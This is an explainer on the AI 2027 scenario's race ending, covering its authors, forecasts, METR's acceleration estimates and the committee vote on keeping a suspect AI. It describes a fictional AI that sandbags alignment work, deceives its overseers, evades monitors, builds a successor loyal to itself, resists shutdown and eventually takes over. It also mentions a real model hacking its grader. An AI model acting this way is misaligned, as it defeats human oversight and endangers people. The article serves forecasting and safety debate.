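# How the AI 2027 scenario moves misaligned AI into government, military and industry

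## What is AI 2027, and what happens in its race ending?

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published online on 3 April 2025, is a scenario that describes, mostly month by month, how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 onwards. In the story, an American company automates its own research and within about a year has an AI far more capable than any person. The company's safety researchers find signs that the AI is working against them, and the company has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, which the authors wrote first and found most plausible, the company keeps using the AI. The AI becomes an adviser to officials, then runs weapons programmes and robot factories, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

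### Who wrote it, and how

The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit that forecasts AI and is funded by donations and grants. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until 2024. Much of the early interest in *AI 2027* came from a blog post he wrote in August 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". More than a year before ChatGPT existed, the post predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Some of its other predictions were wrong, including a wave of AI-generated propaganda.

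He had four co-authors. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, a group that advises American policymakers. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, worked out the numbers on computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered part-time to make the prose readable.

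In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says he wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that until they reached an ending. They threw out the draft and started again many times. They extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores for the near future, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of war game) and comments from more than 100 people for the rest.

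AI 2027 was published with supplements containing numerical forecasts, but its story is only partly based on them. Dean's computing forecast came early and went more or less straight into the text, as did the team's favourite guess about what the AI would want. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came late. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story by a year at that point would have meant a lot of rewriting, so those forecasts mainly explain the authors' reasoning, though they did affect the spacing between milestones. The overall timeline was initially close to Kokotajlo's own estimate at the start of the project.

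AI 2027 includes some unlikely events on purpose, because Lifland thinks a story built from the likeliest event for each month comes out too calm. A drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month is unlikely in each one, but has about an 84% chance of happening at least once over five years. Lifland now thinks the scenario probably includes too few such events. On the large points (the date, whether the AI is misaligned, how far the government gets involved), the authors tried to write down what they thought most likely. They were less confident about the details. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI ends up with.

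### The companies, the models and the terms

AI 2027 calls its leading American AI company OpenBrain, a fictional name chosen to avoid singling out a real company. OpenBrain's American rivals trail it by three to nine months. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, is also fictional and stands in for real firms such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI) of OpenBrain's best model, and from then on DeepCent stays close behind. By October the gap is two months, and that gap is the standing argument against slowing down.

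OpenBrain trains its models to follow the Spec, a written document of goals, rules and principles. Real companies have similar documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In both the story and reality, training shapes a model's behaviour, but no one can reliably look inside the model to check whether the rules took hold. In an appendix to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) guess how far each model from Agent-2 to Agent-4 has absorbed the Spec. The table combines those guesses with the story's account of the other models.

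| Model | Arrives | What it is | Does it share its developers' aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | A coding and research assistant, public from early 2026 | Seems to, but often flatters its users |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost a match for the best human research engineers | Mostly |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | A superhuman coder | No, but it isn't plotting |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher | No, and it works against them |
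| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Agent-4's own design for a successor | No, it serves Agent-4 |
| Consensus-1 | 2029 | The joint replacement for the American and Chinese AIs | No, it serves both of the AIs it replaces |

An AI is misaligned when it has goals other than those its developers tried to instil. Similarly, parents who want their daughter to learn, and reward her for good marks, may raise a child who wants good marks instead. The difference usually shows only when she can get the marks without learning, such as by copying a friend's homework. Agent-3 is in roughly the same position. It has learned to produce what looks good to OpenBrain, and it has no larger plan. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, which means it knows its goals differ from OpenBrain's and acts to protect them.

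Deployment means putting a model to use. Internal deployment is use by the company that built the model, for its own work, as when its engineers have an unreleased model write and test the company's code. External deployment is use by anybody else, such as a man who asks a public chatbot to draft a complaint to his landlord, or a cabinet secretary with private access to an unreleased model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement counts only external deployment. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in-house, so in May 2027 the British government knows nothing about them.

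### Two endings from one vote

Both endings start in October 2027. A whistleblower has given the *New York Times* an internal memo on the evidence against Agent-4, and the White House has set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives in response. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 internally. It votes six to four to continue in the Race ending, and six to four to slow down and reassess in the Slowdown ending.

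After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The copies contradict one another when questioned separately. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries in order to build a successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company then goes back to older models and trains a new line of AIs. The first, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read. Humanity survives, and a small committee of executives and officials holds enormous power.

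Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote this branch second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They don't recommend it as a plan. Lifland adds that they worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried for some time to write a version in which humanity takes more than a few months to solve the problem, but couldn't come up with politics that seemed realistic.

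In the Slowdown ending, too, AI advises the President, directs the building of robot factories, designs weapons and negotiates a treaty with China. The difference between the two outcomes is whether the American AI in those positions is aligned.

### The Race ending by date

- March 2027: OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a faster and cheaper coder than its best engineers.
- September 2027: Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research, and the safety team finds signs of sabotage.
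- October 2027: The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to continue internal deployment of Agent-4.
- November 2027: OpenBrain puts Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to serve itself, to work inside the company.
- December 2027: Leading members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders gain direct access to Agent-5.
- Mid-2028: OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public.
- 2028: The American and Chinese armed forces speed up their use of AI, and both countries open special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and ordinary regulation doesn't apply.
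- End of 2028: The zones turn out a million new robots a month.
- 2029: The United States and China agree by treaty to replace their AIs with Consensus-1.
- Late 2029: New zones open all over the world.
- Early 2030: Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live.
- Mid-2030: Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

### What the authors claimed for it

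The title has caused a lot of confusion. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' mode, or single most likely year, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work as well as a human expert. The mode can fall well before the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and spread the rest over the following decades, with a smaller chance for each year. That person would consider 2027 the most likely year but still think AGI will probably arrive later.

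Newspapers reported that the team behind AI 2027 had been confident of 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's reply, gives the median forecasts for April 2025 as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Both men have revised their dates since. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and moved later during the writing, but the team did not change the story's date. On launch day, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning he saw roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. He also admitted that changing the date would have been annoying.

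AI 2027 was meant as a prediction, but one with wide margins of error. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in their foreword that "much of this is guesswork", and they interrupt the story twice to warn that it is becoming more speculative.

When the story reaches the end of 2026, AI 2027 gives its first warning about the forecast's uncertainty (Appendix C in the PDF edition). Up to that point, the authors are largely extending straight lines on graphs. From 2027, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the effects compound, and the old trend lines become a poorer guide. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of the work of an OpenBrain research engineer to outperforming all humans at everything. That is roughly the authors' median guess, and they think it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from about ten weeks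 to five years.

The second warning (Appendix L) comes just before the committee's vote. By then the AI is more capable than the best humans in most fields, and the authors compare guessing its strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They continued in detail because ending the story there, with a statement that a sufficiently clever system would find some way to win, would have lost much of the exercise's value. The officials' reliance on Agent-5, the robot factories, the treaty and the killing are therefore all in the part of the scenario its authors are least sure about.

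## What happens inside the company before the AI has power outside it?

Between March and November 2027, OpenBrain goes from having an AI that codes better than its engineers to having one whose work no human can check. OpenBrain needs only internal deployment to get there, because it uses each model to build the next. The company also sells weaker models, including a cheap version of Agent-3 from July, but the research that leads to Agent-5 doesn't depend on how customers use them.

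### Agent-3 codes faster than OpenBrain can do research

OpenBrain develops Agent-3 with the help of thousands of copies of Agent-2. It gives a model plenty of time and many attempts at each problem, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model to produce them quickly. Then it repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became superhuman in much the same way.

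OpenBrain also lets Agent-3 think without words. The AIs of 2025 had to work through long problems by writing notes to themselves, which their developers could read. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which can carry more than 1,000 times as much information but which humans can't understand. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project knew of no leading company that did this in its best models. The project expects misalignment to be much easier to notice, and the outlook to be better than in its story, if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English.

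OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together can do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research. Someone still has to think of an experiment, wait for it to run on the company's chips, work out what the results mean and decide what to try next.

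Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that an AI like this would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster. The overall gain is smaller because research includes work other than coding. For example, if researchers spend 80 days of a 100-day project coding, then coding 100 times faster cuts those 80 days to less than one. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes about 21 days, which is about five times faster. Even instant coding couldn't bring it below 20 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If coding took up only half of the 100 days, faster coding could at most double the project's speed.

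OpenBrain keeps its human researchers mainly for their "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Taste is hard to train into an AI because results are slow to arrive and there are fewer examples to learn from. But now that coding takes very little effort, OpenBrain can quickly build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks. By June, 250,000 copies of Agent-3 use 6% of the company's computing power, and experiments use another 25%. Research would slow by half if the humans left, but most of them can no longer contribute anything useful. When they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago.

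### What the progress multiplier measures

AI 2027 describes this acceleration with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments, but excludes progress from using more chips, which the scenario puts at about half of the total. Agent-3's multiplier of 4 in March 2027 therefore only roughly doubles the overall pace at which OpenBrain's AI improves. The multiplier reaches 10 in June and 25 in August.

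A high multiplier can't last forever. Suppose that every year, human researchers halve the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. With a multiplier of 100, AIs would halve it every 3.65 days. If they could keep that up for a year, a training run that used to cost $100 million would cost far less than a trillionth of a cent. But training can only be made so efficient. If humans would run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs would run out after 18 to 37 days, having halved the cost five to ten times. Ten halvings would make training about 1,000 times cheaper.

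Progress also gets harder long before it stops, as researchers use up the easy ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by estimating how long humans would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power. They then divide that time by a multiplier that rises along the way. The table gives their estimates, which assume the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

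| Milestone | Date in the Race ending | Forecast date (80% range) | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
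| Superintelligence, vastly better than the best humans at every mental task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | Not applicable |

The 19 years between the second and third milestones would shrink to about nine months at a constant multiplier of 25, and to about four weeks at 250. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during this step, which takes three months in the story.

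*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the human times add up to well over a century, so the forecast of about a year depends almost entirely on the multipliers. Part of this objection can be answered, because a superhuman AI researcher can by definition do every part of a researcher's job, so human judgement would no longer slow it down. But it would still have to wait for experiments, and nobody has seen how much research such an AI could do with a fixed number of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of the human times are also very uncertain. Their 80% range for the last step is 2.4 to a million years, and in December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

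### How training turns Agent-4 against OpenBrain

In September 2027, Agent-3's research produces Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so for them a year passes every week. Despite their number, the copies make AI research only about 50 times faster, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips to test all their ideas.

Agent-4 is misaligned because of what OpenBrain rewards. Most of its training rewards it for succeeding at long, difficult tasks. A small part is meant to make it honest, but OpenBrain can only reward honesty where it can check the facts. It can check whether a program runs more easily than whether Agent-4 considered every objection to a plan, as it claims. If Agent-4 makes that claim falsely and scores higher than it would have by telling the truth, it learns to lie.

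AI 2027 guesses at how training changes the AI's goals. Agent-3 starts out as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. During its training on long tasks, it learns that information, resources and the good opinion of its supervisors help with almost everything. At first it seeks them in order to be a better assistant. But reasoning from that goal every time takes effort, so training gradually removes the reason, and the AI comes to seek these things for their own sake.

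Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3, gets much more of this training, and ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. Individual copies are switched off all the time and don't mind, but the group as a whole tries to preserve itself, as a company does while its staff come and go. In the story, Agent-4 doesn't care what humans want, though AI 2027 says a real AI in its position might well care to some extent.

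Some evidence supports the early part of this account. The AI Futures Project cites a case in which OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating its grading system during training, partly because it had written "let's hack" in its notes. The case shows that rewards can teach a model to cheat. The scenario also requires a model that cheats on its tasks to go on to form plans against its developer, which the case doesn't show.

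### Why it stays in the datacentre

Agent-4 could probably break out of OpenBrain's datacentre, but it has little reason to. OpenBrain supplies it with chips and trusts it with more work every month, including the design of its successor. An escaped copy would have to find its own computing power, and OpenBrain would eventually notice the escape.

*AI 2027* acknowledges that a real AI might decide differently. It might doubt that it could pass its goals on to a successor, or expect that a company in a hurry would respond weakly if it caught the AI. Outside the company, the AI could also act without human approval. According to the *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI, agents inside real AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without humans knowing.

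### The warning signs

OpenBrain finds signs that something is wrong. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks. Noise should make them worse, so Agent-4 may have been underperforming on purpose. Detectors that look for thoughts of deception or takeover also keep going off, sometimes while Agent-4 is working on something unrelated.

Neither sign proves much, because the detectors give false alarms and Agent-4 has to think about deception anyway for its safety research. The safety team has also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and found that its methods couldn't reliably detect or correct the misalignment. So OpenBrain might not know if Agent-4 were working against it, but that isn't evidence that Agent-4 is. Less worried colleagues add that an AI under constant watch in a secure datacentre can't do much harm. The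 safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but the Oversight Committee votes to carry on with Agent-4.

OpenBrain notices signs of a problem, but a real company may not be so lucky. AI 2027 describes it as very plausible that nobody would notice anything, since Agent-4 is better at AI research than the people checking it. It also leaves open how much effort a real company would put into looking.

### How Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to itself

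Like OpenBrain before it, Agent-4 now has to work out how to build an AI that shares its goals. It has far more help than OpenBrain, which has about ten human alignment researchers and many Agent-3 copies whose judgement the researchers can't fully trust. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies of itself, now working at 60 times human speed. It can do most of the work openly, because making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 takes almost the same research as making it follow the Spec. When people ask for explanations, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing ones.

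Agent-4 isn't sure exactly what it wants, so it puts off the question. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, by gathering power and removing threats, because power and safety will be useful whatever Agent-4 later decides it wants.

Agent-4 also works out how its own network operates. Ordinary training improves a network through many small adjustments and can get stuck when no small change would help, but an AI that understands the network can redesign whole parts of it. Agent-4 rewrites much of itself as orderly code, producing Agent-5, which is faster and more intelligent. Humans can read the code, but it is too long and strange for them to understand.

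In November 2027 OpenBrain puts 400,000 copies of Agent-5 to work. The company still uses older models to watch for trouble, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far less capable than Agent-5, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 has no power outside the company yet, and it next aims to get some.

### How real progress compares with the story

All of this takes eight months in the scenario, but early checks suggested that real AI was moving more slowly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. AI was also speeding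 up research less than predicted, mainly because the forecast started from too high an estimate of how much it was helping at the start of 2025.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the run from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecast also assumed slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the run to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimated pace from 65% to about 75%.

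Their forecasts also moved back and forth. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, largely because they now expected less help from AI before that point. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that reality was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario. The median forecasts for automated coding were then November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

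They disagreed partly because it is hard to measure how much AI helps. One METR study found that it made people only 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its own staff in April 2026, their answers averaged a fourfold speed-up in coding. But in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people tend to be bad at judging how much AI helps them.

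### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, as well as on what the staff thought. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025.

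These figures are less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than its rivals do. The tests also mostly have clear answers, and a company can get faster at improving those scores without speeding up its open-ended research as much.

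The public can't check much of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is especially hard to judge, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

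Anthropic's estimate was not far from METR's. The company said in an August document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator from figures in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

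### What the estimate did to the forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's report to mean that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That fits METR's figures, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

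An overall acceleration of 1.7 also implies a larger speedup in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates the speedup needed for a full doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Chips contribute part of the progress, so algorithms have to improve two to three times faster to double the total. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If chips and labour matter about equally, the labour needed rises with the square of the gain in algorithms, so a threefold gain takes nine times as much labour. Cotra therefore estimates that for a doubling, AI must have sped up the researchers' own work four to nine times.

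Cotra's figure for today is higher still, at about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but Cotra's depends on how much chips and labour each contribute, and the staff's depends on self-assessment of a kind METR distrusts.

Lifland and colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They count it as having arrived roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. AI 2027 sets this in August 2027. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027.

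Other researchers had found less reason to expect this. Before METR's report appeared, Todd thought in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A good new technique can speed up a company's progress for a while even if AI does none of the research.

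METR's report is still the best evidence that AI is now responsible for the acceleration, because its researchers saw inside the company. But the new forecasts depend heavily on that report. If progress is really 1.4 times faster and AI causes 80% of the speedup, AI alone makes progress only about 1.3 times faster. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. They also assume that no one deliberately slows AI development, although they would like companies and governments to slow it.

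## Why do officials let the company keep using a suspect AI?

By October 2027, OpenBrain's leaders now share decisions about Agent-4 with government representatives on the Oversight Committee, which votes to keep using Agent-4. The officials have seats because of a defence contract that OpenBrain took on a year earlier for other reasons.

### How a defence contract gives the government a say

In late 2026 the Defense Department starts paying OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. The AI Futures Project imagines a flexible agreement that avoids many of the Pentagon's usual purchasing rules, though it isn't at all confident about that detail. The contract is public, but OpenBrain doesn't draw attention to it. It changes little at first because bureaucracy and procurement are slow.

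The contract matters more later, as the government keeps adding to it without needing Congress to pass a law. The government adds security requirements in February 2027, and by May the contract requires security clearances. In October the government amends it again to create the Oversight Committee.

Few people know enough to object. When Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 officials and China's spies know what it can do. Of the 200 staff, 140 work on making the models more capable and ten on alignment. Five of the 50 officials come from the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. The rest come from the White House and the defence, energy and cybersecurity agencies.

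OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company. The AI Futures Project expects Congress and the courts to be too slow, divided or poorly informed. The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at the same time. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers, who lead the tech industry, tell him this would ruin a valuable company, and he settles for tighter security.

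China steals Agent-2 before the new rules take effect. An older AI that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the transfer, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

After the theft, officials mostly think of a powerful AI as something China might steal. Tighter security makes theft harder, but it doesn't help if the AI itself is working against its owners. By September, fear of Chinese hackers has led OpenBrain to have Agent-4 protect the company's network.

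The security clearances also have the side effect of sidelining or removing some of the people most likely to raise the alarm. Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a clearance within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because they might talk to the press. It still misses a Chinese spy, whom the government catches in August by wiretapping employees.

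In August the President asks whether the AIs are really on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. A small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, but they consider this unlikely, and the intelligence agencies mainly worry that such an AI would ally itself with a foreign power. The government and OpenBrain agree to set up an emergency shutdown system for the datacentres, but someone would have to decide that the evidence was strong enough to use it.

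### The debate and the vote

The safety team's memo about Agent-4 reaches the *New York Times* in October. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and alignment researchers. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The White House worries about the AI, job losses and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It considers replacing the chief executive, but backs down when employees protest. Instead it sets up the Oversight Committee and tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and now has proper supervision.

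The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are passing in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be misaligned. They see a serious chance that Agent-4 will take over if OpenBrain keeps trusting it.

Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. America would lose its lead by slowing down, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely.

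The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise, in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

The compromise lets the majority feel that it has dealt with the risk, but OpenBrain only changes the Spec slightly and retrains Agent-4 a little. This makes the warning signs disappear without changing Agent-4's goals. The worried researchers now have less evidence, and Agent-4 is more careful.

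### The race argument

The case for continuing has four premises, two of which its supporters in the story leave mostly unspoken:

1. DeepCent is two months behind and won't stop.
2. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, so the danger of using it is small enough to accept.
3. If OpenBrain pauses, China will take the lead.
4. Whichever country leads in AI will control the future.

The safety team wants OpenBrain to go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent AI. Calling this a "pause" exaggerates it, because research would continue. Going back would slow OpenBrain down while DeepCent, which is two months behind, kept improving. But in August, before Agent-4 existed, OpenBrain's progress multiplier was already 25, compared with 10 for DeepCent.

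The evidence is circumstantial too, but people often take precautions against dangers they can't prove. Suppose the committee sees a 30% chance that Agent-4 is working against it, and thinks an AI takeover would be twice as bad as China winning the race. Carrying on is then better only if slowing down has more than a 60% chance of losing the race. This calculation is crude because it assumes that slowing down would completely remove the danger from Agent-4 and that carrying on would guarantee an American win. But it shows that the committee can't decide based only on how weak the evidence is. It also has to consider how likely a slowdown is to lose the race, and how bad losing would be.

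Weak evidence is also a reason to look for more. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain investigates further and soon has enough proof to shut Agent-4 down.

Pausing to check OpenBrain's AI might not hand China a lasting lead, because the White House drew up a plan in August that could give OpenBrain more computing power. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, the government could transfer other American AI companies' datacentres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for China's DeepCent. But if the other companies resisted, the AI Futures Project expects severe political and legal problems.

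A treaty also seems more plausible than the committee is told. China approached American diplomats about arms control in August without success, so a deal seems unlikely partly because the United States has shown no interest in one. Officials do have reasons to doubt a treaty, since the country that is behind gains the most from a pause and China stole Agent-2 only eight months before the committee meets.

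The last premise is the weakest, because leading in AI gives America control over the future only if America controls its AI. If Agent-4 is misaligned, winning the race puts Agent-4 in charge. The argument therefore assumes that Agent-4 is loyal enough to use, which is what the committee is supposed to be deciding.

DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings, so a Chinese lead wouldn't put the Chinese government in control for long either. The race argument is much stronger if both AIs are probably loyal to their makers, because the winner would then be a government. The committee has little evidence that either AI is loyal.

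### China offers to stop

In November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's General Secretary wants both countries to slow down. He knows that advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans want their government to negotiate.

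OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while America is winning, and he agrees with them. A month earlier, the company's supporters had argued against stopping because America's lead was too small to risk. If a small lead and a larger one are both reasons to continue, it is hard to see what size of lead would justify stopping.

The AI Futures Project doesn't assume that a more cautious President would get a treaty. In the Slowdown ending, China wants a mutual slowdown in December 2027 and considers war if it can't get one. Both countries have worked on ways to check that the other is keeping its promises, but neither fully trusts these methods or wants to look weak, so they reach no agreement for the time being.

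The project now argues for such a deal in real life. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan in which Larsen and his colleagues call for an agreement between all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Larsen wants the development of superintelligence to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

### What the opposite vote changes

In the Slowdown ending, the committee has the same memo, the same AI and the same rival two months behind. But public pressure and the members' own fears lead two of the ten to vote differently, so the committee decides six to four to slow down.

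OpenBrain loses its lead, as the race argument predicts. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times, but its replacement, Safer-1, speeds it up barely 20 times, and by December DeepCent has caught up. But the President has already used the Defense Production Act, in November, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The five companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the combined project. OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and by February 2028 it is ahead again, speeding up AI research 200 times, against 150 for DeepCent.

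In AI 2027, America loses its lead for only a couple of months when it slows down. The scenario presents the committee's choice in this ending as the better one.

The slowdown ending came from a search for a path that left humans in control, so it isn't evidence that a real slowdown would go this well. The ending depends on the leaders of rival companies cooperating, China holding back from war, and researchers producing an aligned AI by January.

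For this ending to happen, Agent-4 also has to let the committee restrict it. An AI that can outwit OpenBrain's researchers might talk the committee out of the restrictions or prepare for them. The ending makes more sense if Agent-4 is much better at AI research than at office politics, or if OpenBrain cuts off its shared memory before Agent-4 learns about the vote.

The vote matters because, if OpenBrain keeps Agent-4, Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which then arranges the evidence that the committee sees. The committee can still discover in October that it has made a mistake, but a few weeks later it has to rely on Agent-5 to report one.

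### What American officials did in 2026

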